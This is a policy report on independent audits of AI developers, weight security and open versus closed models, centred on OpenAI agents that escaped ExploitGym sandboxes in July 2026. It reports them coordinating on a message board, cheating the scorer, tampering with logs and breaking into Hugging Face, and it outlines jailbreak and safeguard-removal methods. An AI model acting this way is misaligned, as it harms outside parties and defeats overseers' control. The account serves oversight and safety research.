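Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort evaluations by the reviewer's distance from the developer. A developer's staff carry out first-party evaluations, contractors carry out second-party ones, and people with no contract carry out third-party ones. Most reviews of unreleased models probably fall between these categories, because nobody can examine an unreleased model without some agreement with its developer. The terms of that agreement determine how independent the review is.

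Money is the most obvious concern. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about reviewers who work inside AI companies. The signatories want reviewers that no frontier AI company owns or governs, and that neither do other significant business with these companies nor accept payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets similar criteria, including that reviewers hold no equity in the company.

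Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that AI companies have often paid reviewers for testing services and hired away the reviewers' staff with better pay. Nguyen wants the companies to disclose these arrangements and to fund a separate nonprofit that would give grants to reviewers. The money would still come from the industry, but a company could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by cancelling a contract.

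A company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. The letter's signatories therefore want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let them tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

The right to publish is the most contested of these terms. According to Nguyen, Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that reviewers could publish without the companies' editorial control, apart from limited redactions. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Few people would object to a company removing real trade secrets, but readers cannot tell whether it has removed a secret or something embarrassing unless the reviewer is free to say that something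 is missing and whether it affected the conclusions.

### What each kind of access can establish

"Independent testing" can mean an afternoon with a chatbot or weeks with a company's internal records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains the differences. When it was written, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had mostly looked at inputs and outputs. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code.

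With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. This can prove that a failure exists and estimate how often it occurs. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it produces concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves.

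Reviewers with only black-box access cannot prove that a failure is absent, because there are too many possible inputs to try. They also cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

A pilot in August 2026 addressed the last of these problems. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, on hardware that kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and the public got no safety score. The method still relies on Google for part of the chain of trust, but weakens the excuse that a proper test must expose one side's secrets.

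If the developer switches off the filters, or supplies a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse, the reviewer can measure what the model is able to do. Running the same tests on the ordinary version then shows how much protection the safeguards add. A reviewer who can fine-tune the model can also look for abilities that training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning is essential in a review of any model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

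White-box access lets a reviewer inspect a model's weights and internal calculations. The reviewer can compute how small changes to an input would change the output and use this to find inputs that make the model fail, which is much more efficient than guessing. Attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on those closed models, whose weights they lacked.

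White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box reviewer can only collect conversations in which the model did not flatter a conservative or a liberal, while a white-box reviewer can train a simple classifier on the model's internal signals. If the classifier cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model is unlikely to tailor its answers to their politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet analysed a large model thoroughly.

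Reviewers can examine a model without receiving a copy of its weights, which developers worry they would leak. The developer can let them run any analysis they choose through a remote interface, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, or have them work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar approach, sending more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. A remote interface does not fully protect the weights, because a reviewer could reconstruct them from the results of some calculations. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than reviewers do, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

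Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to a developer's code, training data, methods and internal test results. With these, a reviewer can trace a fault to its cause, see which dangers the company has already tested for, and judge whether it acted responsibly when it found a problem. None of this is visible in the weights, so a reviewer with complete access to the model can still miss a warning that the company's staff wrote down and ignored.

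A company can give a reviewer its files but withhold the model, or do the reverse, so the four kinds of access can't be ranked in a single order. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditor had.

### Reviewers without an invitation

Thousands of people outside AI companies look for flaws in AI systems already on the market. Longpre and Appel summarise a 34-author proposal from March 2025 for making this work safer and more useful. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which can put honest researchers at legal risk if the terms are read broadly. Under the proposal, developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules of engagement. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University,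 has long campaigned for similar protection for people who study online platforms.

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Many companies provide only an email address, and those that pay for reports of flaws often accept only security flaws. Under the proposal, a researcher would fill in a standard report, naming the system, describing the flaw and how to reproduce it, and stating which policy the flaw violates. If the flaw concerns what the model writes, the researcher should also state how often the bad output appears, rather than rely on a single screenshot.

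A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report of a flaw to everyone who might need to act on it, including other developers, because similar models often share flaws. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay that gives companies time to fix it. The delay is less useful for an open-weight model, because companies can't fix the copies on private machines.

Safe harbour protects people who study what a company has released. It does not give them access to the company's offices or to models the company uses only internally.

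### Open weights after release, closed models before it

Casper and colleagues note that academic research on AI models has historically relied on models whose weights, data and methods were public. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, said in a speech that Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center can test open-weight models without asking anyone, but would rather reach agreements with developers so it can also test their models before release.

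| Access | Open-weight model, after release | Closed model, before release |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Anyone with the hardware, as often as they like | Reviewers the developer admits |
| No safeguards | Anyone can remove them | Only if the developer provides such a version |
| Weights and internal workings | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Only if the developer allows it, remotely or on site |
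| Documents and staff | Whatever the developer chooses to share | Whatever the developer chooses to share |

Open weights are a great advantage in the first three rows but not in the last. Many teams with no ties to the developer can check each other's results. They can't stop the release, because it has already happened, but their findings can still warn users, improve the next model, and expose flaws that closed models share.

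The difference in timing is also partly the developer's choice, because a developer that plans to publish its weights can invite reviewers first. An open-weight model can therefore be reviewed before release by invited reviewers, who can still influence the release, and later by anyone, while a closed model may never get that public review.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what reviewing a closed model on the developer's terms can involve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the conduct of the OpenAI agents behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits in July and August.

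The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so METR could not test how it would behave under other conditions. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

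OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and produced a much broader set. METR then took 100 random messages, tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and estimated from this that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on their main message board. This check makes the findings much more credible, because OpenAI had selected the data.

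METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and added one of the seven questions the two sides agreed on. Those questions did not cover four things a regulator would want to know: whether the episode was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate.

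OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, other than a general account of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This partly helps readers judge whether OpenAI removed material because it was secret or because it was embarrassing. Even a reviewer that takes no fee can come under pressure, because companies may not invite it back. METR admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its substantive claims.

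METR also had little time. Many of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so it relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran the same model. METR found that the model often accepted the view of events given by the agents under investigation uncritically, and could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

METR had worked on similar terms for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see confidential evidence, but each company had to approve what confidential evidence became public. Anthropic has since improved its terms. It announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a pilot on 16 November. NPR's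 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act.

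### What a reviewer can check against

Even a reviewer with full access needs a standard to judge a company by. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that such a standard exists for the risk of people losing control of AI. Cotra was one of the METR employees who worked at OpenAI, but she writes in a personal capacity.

An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, or its claims with the facts. Cotra argues that neither comparison is possible yet. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Most of the companies' safety claims are too general to prove or disprove.

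Cotra concludes that reviewers should first produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Shared standards would follow, with enforcement across the industry and internationally. Cotra gives three reasons for publishing instead of passing the evidence around in private:

- Competing companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with each other, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents.
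- Scientists outside the industry could help to write the standards. They have less to gain from speed than company employees do.
- Readers could judge the reviewers. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

One objection to publishing all the evidence is that some of it is dangerous or commercially valuable. Anthropic gives this reason for showing reviewers material that it keeps from the public and having them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Cotra accepts that there will be redactions, and notes that METR itself published its methods but not the prompts or code behind its analysis. They differ mainly on how much outsiders should have to take on trust.

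Cotra's argument is convincing for loss of control, but reviewers can already audit some narrower claims. Even without a theory of what makes AI safe, they can check whether a company ran the tests it described, reported all the results, and followed its own written policy.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, takes up an even more basic question, which is whether the system that reviewers tested is the one that people are using. A company can change a model without changing its name, and outsiders currently have no means of noticing. Tang proposes three steps:

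1. The developer publishes a hash with each version it deploys. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The developer also runs the model in a way that always gives the same output for the same input, so that others can repeat a test.
2. The safety tests run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program ran there. It keeps a complete record that nobody can alter afterwards.
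3. The developer deposits an identical copy of the system with a third party, which releases it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are already stronger on every risk that the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the old records.

Until that release, Tang adds, cryptographic proofs could show that a particular model produced particular outputs without revealing its weights.

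Tang's scheme would make it much harder to test one model and sell another, or to leave the worst transcripts out of a safety report, but it wouldn't improve the tests themselves. The hash would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, because changing these can alter its behaviour even when the weights stay the same. The first step is very easy for open-weight models, because anyone can compute the hash of a downloaded file, though a customer who rents the model from a hosting company still has to trust that company. The third step would eventually turn a closed model into an open one, and many developers would presumably refuse it unless the law required it.

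Nguyen wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation for AI that could certify and fund reviewers, set rules, respond to incidents and enforce standards. Certifying models as safe would run into the problem that Cotra describes, but the organisation could begin with rules for the reviews themselves. It could require companies to disclose what they pay reviewers, guarantee reviewers access for a fixed period whatever they find, let them report what a company has removed, and require proof of which system they tested. US financial auditors already work under common standards from an oversight board and legal limits on conflicts of interest. August would extend AI audits beyond released products to testing environments, such as the one where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

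## Secure infrastructure and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An auditor inspecting an AI company's computers has two separate problems to look for. Someone might steal the weights and run a private copy without the developer's filters or monitoring. Or a model running on those computers might go beyond its task, for example by getting onto the internet and breaking into other people's machines. In that case the damage comes from the developer's own hardware, and the weights may never be copied elsewhere.

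Some precautions, such as disconnecting a group of computers from the internet, make it harder both for thieves to steal a model's weights and for a misbehaving model to get out. Others help with only one of these problems, so a developer can handle one well and the other badly. Encrypting stored weights does not restrain a model while it runs, and even an excellent test environment does not prevent the theft of a second copy of the weights that an employee keeps on a laptop.

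### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. They defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

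| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everybody | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
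| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. SL4 limits outgoing data because the weights of frontier models fill terabytes, so a thief who can only remove data slowly needs a long time to steal them and is more likely to get caught.

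The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Whether a company has reached SL4 or SL5 is therefore partly a matter of judgement, even if it has implemented every measure on the list. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

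There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". In May 2026 the first edition of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out requirements for data centres. Developers can use these as a target, but the standard does not show that any of them has met it. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences private, but less reason to withhold their security level from a regulator or to stop an independent reviewer from confirming it.

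Know-how, meaning the techniques that make AI systems better, is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to it. Know-how is harder to secure than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. A developer that has published its weights may still have know-how to protect.

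RAND's scale does not cover the second job, containing a running system, but some of its advice applies to both jobs. From SL3 upwards, RAND advises defenders to assume that an attacker may already be inside, or may know of flaws that the software's makers do not. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents were already inside and knew of such flaws.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it left out filters that protect its public products. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, played a smaller part.

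The agents' behaviour had started to go wrong two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on a shared internal service on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled the later incident did not realise what was happening.

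On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and took it down. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. It revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

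The agents then looked for the answers to their tasks. Several guessed that Hugging Face might store them. On 10 July one agent found 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and shared them with the others. The agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from access to one small part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

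*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents saw many internal passwords and keys, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a related test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it asked only for a simulation. This is consistent with the agents trying to get answers rather than cause damage, though Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

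Agents also kept attacking OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, and an alert that day finally led the company to stop the tests.

### Detection, refusal and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and press accounts differ on how. Perrigo reported that, by the company's account, it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model after a closed one had refused. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two steps. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model that the disclosure does not name to sort serious warnings from everyday noise, first flagged the break-in. Staff then tried to work out what the intruder had done, and it was at this stage that they met the refusals. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* gives the same order of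 events. The Chinese model therefore helped Hugging Face analyse the attack, but there is no evidence that it detected the intrusion.

Hugging Face staff wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried the APIs of leading closed models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. These models refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected, and the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, never left the company.

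Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It could not tell whether the intruder had tricked a closed model or was running an open-weight one without restrictions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

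### Why the agents did it

METR and Redwood Research investigated about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that ran in separate sandboxes. The investigators' limited access made some questions impossible to answer. METR found that the agents had taken less than four hours to develop a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. The agents spent the following days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheats, and in some cases tried to tamper with logs.

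Some agents had read on the internet that the scorer would check how they found an answer as well as whether it was correct, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI concluded that agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answers, and that the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

The test contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents that got results by interfering with the systems around them, so the model had partly learned its later behaviour. Agents also influenced each other. One hesitated to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".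 Others saw what was happening and refused to take part.

The tests also lacked some safeguards. OpenAI later ran them with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitors that search agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

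### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the research models behind the attack and secured their weights, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It also stopped using ExploitGym.

Under the plan OpenAI published in August, risky agents would run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that one flaw should not be enough to let them out. Monitors would read the chain of thought in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If a monitor raised one of the most serious alerts, staff would have to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also began training its models to report a broken task, or to stop, instead of looking for a way around it. It paused some training of models it planned to release, and at the end of August its largest planned run of reinforcement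 learning (training by reward) was still on hold.

Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI published the plan. Some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other research needed further upgrades first. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was still developing a tool for staff to find and halt tests anywhere in its systems, and a way to end a test if nobody responded to an alert.

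A tool for halting tests is of little use if the people on call decide not to use it. On 27 June, staff knew about the message board and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is at least as important as the tool because it makes pausing the default. Under that rule, the June alert should have led to a pause if OpenAI had classed it as serious enough. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that these systems work. A reviewer could test them by asking OpenAI to stage a breach without warning the people on call, then timing how long they take to stop it.

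### Closed does not mean contained

OpenAI never released the main model in this incident, but its agents still ended up on Hugging Face's servers. Keeping a model's weights private limits who can run it without restricting what it does for them.

Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. METR said, according to The Decoder, that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It is less clear how many of those incidents reached anyone outside the company involved. Developers of open-weight models run the same risk when they test powerful agents on their own machines before release.

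OpenAI could reply that a model without its usual safeguards is a poor example of a closed model. This is a fair defence of ChatGPT, but developers sometimes have to remove the safeguards to find out what a model can do. Containment matters most during these tests because little else holds the model back.

The incident is also good evidence that defenders sometimes need model weights they control. Hugging Face had an urgent and legitimate task, and the closed models it tried would not do much of it. This became a central argument for the industry alliance formed that month to build open security tools. Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion, advising companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

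Closed developers can solve part of the problem by relaxing their safeguards for vetted defenders. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme for such defenders after the attack. A company that joins such a programme in advance may avoid refusals, but it still has to send its logs, including any passwords in them, to another company during an emergency, and it depends on that company's permission. Defenders with the hardware and staff to run an open-weight model avoid both problems. One incident is not enough to tell how many defenders would be better off with each approach.

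None of this shows that the research model would have been safer if OpenAI had published it. OpenAI could find the copies, shut them down and encrypt the weights, which nobody could have done with copies on thousands of private machines. It could also run the model with safeguards that greatly reduced its tendency to attack, but anyone with the weights could run it without those safeguards. The link between the two investigations came from files and alerts that OpenAI held. If a stranger had been running a downloaded model, Hugging Face might still not know where the attack came from.

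The defenders in this case did not seem to need the same model as the attacker, even if release would have given it to them, as its supporters might argue. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, though it was presumably weaker than OpenAI's research model, since open models generally trailed the best closed ones. This supports keeping capable open-weight models available to defenders, but it is little evidence on whether developers should publish the most capable ones.

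The incident does not show that openness is more dangerous either, because nobody compared open models with closed ones. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Everyone who runs a copy of such an open model will then have to contain it, including people with far fewer security staff than OpenAI had in July.

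## The argument for dividing by openness

Critics and defenders of open-weight models both want the law to treat these models differently from closed ones. Critics want stricter rules, in some cases a ban, because a developer gives up control of a model by publishing its weights. Defenders want lighter rules because open weights let outsiders inspect a model and spread power by leaving no single company in control of it.

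### The critics' argument

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies.
3. Users can remove the safeguards.
4. Dangerous capabilities reach open models within months of appearing in closed ones.

If all four premises are true, publishing a powerful model's weights can give dangerous help to anyone who wants it, and nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. Critics conclude that openness should trigger stricter rules. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) contains evidence for every premise. However, the institute uses open weights in some of its safety research and does not call for a ban on them.

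### Recall and monitoring

Hardly anyone disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues for more American open models but accepts that they have no "kill switch". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies that favour open models, accepts that modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse.

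A developer that delays releasing a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't withdraw them once they are public. When a few more weeks of testing might reveal a serious danger, it is therefore usually better to wait. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, seems to have reasoned this way in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested safety controls. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that this was said to be a first for a Chinese laboratory.

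Permanence is also one reason people want open models. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, likes having models on his own machine because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. A clinic that builds a tool on downloaded weights has the same assurance. Irreversibility makes a model's benefits last as well as its harms, so it isn't a harm in itself, and a regulator still has to find out which are larger.

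The premise about monitoring also holds for private copies. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains, but nobody screens requests to a model running on a private computer. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warns that criminals can look for unknown software flaws "in the shadows", or fine-tune a model to win fraud victims' trust over a long period with little human supervision.

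Closed developers do not catch everything either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. A company that learns of a jailbreak can at least patch a closed model, and it may have a log of who used it. But developers do not always use the monitoring they have. OpenAI had monitors that could have flagged its agents' behaviour in July, but it did not run them on the tests that went wrong. A law that assumes closed models are monitored would give developers credit for monitoring they may not do.

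### Safeguards that survive modification

The usual way to remove a model's safeguards is to fine-tune it on a few harmful examples. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models resist modification, reports that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Another method, which requires no training on harmful answers, is to find the pattern in the model's internal signals that accompanies a refusal and cancel it out. Sometimes repeating a request a few times is enough, as AISI's testers found when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks.

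Researchers have tried to build safeguards that last, including unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Attackers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if unlearning removed the knowledge, a capable model could still use information that someone pastes into the prompt.

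A more promising idea is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models with and without documents related to biological threats, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood, and did not get worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt.

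*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes what this result means. Two sets of weights can encode the same behaviour yet respond differently to further training. The researchers changed how the unfiltered model's weights encoded its behaviour and, with little effort, made it appear about as resistant as the filtered one. The unfiltered model had seen the dangerous documents, so slow relearning cannot prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The paper concludes that filtering may contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance. That conclusion seems a little strong, since the experiment covers only one family of fairly small models, but the experiment does remove the best evidence that a durable safeguard already exists.

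Filtering would probably be harder for hacking than for biology. A model can be a good programmer without knowing much about biological viruses, but the skills for repairing a security flaw overlap heavily with those for exploiting it.

Companies are also adding safeguards outside the models themselves. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against written rules. It can help a business keep its chatbot's output within those rules, but someone with bad intentions will run a model without it.

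The premise that safeguards can be removed is therefore true of current open models. Unlike the premise about recall, though, it could become false as research advances. A law that assumes every open model's safeguards are removable would give developers no reason to improve them.

### How far open models lag behind

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability by matching each open model to an older closed model of similar ability. It gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had the models try to break into simulated company networks without help. The main network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours.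 GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's newer analysis for the research group Epoch AI, covers GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | What they measured | Lag |
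|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | General ability | About 4 months |

Barry's figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests. All the figures are for the best open model at the time, so most open models are further behind.

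Mozilla bases its estimate on data from METR about how long a task a model can complete half of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If the task length for closed models doubles every *D* months and open models trail by *L* months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. Mozilla puts *D* at 5.5 months and *L* at 4.4, which gives a ratio of about 1.74. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage a task of about seven hours. Open models are improving faster in Mozilla's data, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, but this may not last.

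A four-month lag means that open models now match the closed models of four months ago, but it can't be used to predict when they will reach today's closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI said it could not predict from its July results whether open models would repeat them.

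The lag between closed and open models matters for policy because defenders can use that time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar models were widely available. But if capable open models follow every closed one within half a year, keeping a particular model closed only delays the spread of its abilities, and a regulator should value closure as a delay.

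### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, is the clearest test so far of the four premises together. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and benefits commercially if customers and governments distrust open ones. They acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities too.

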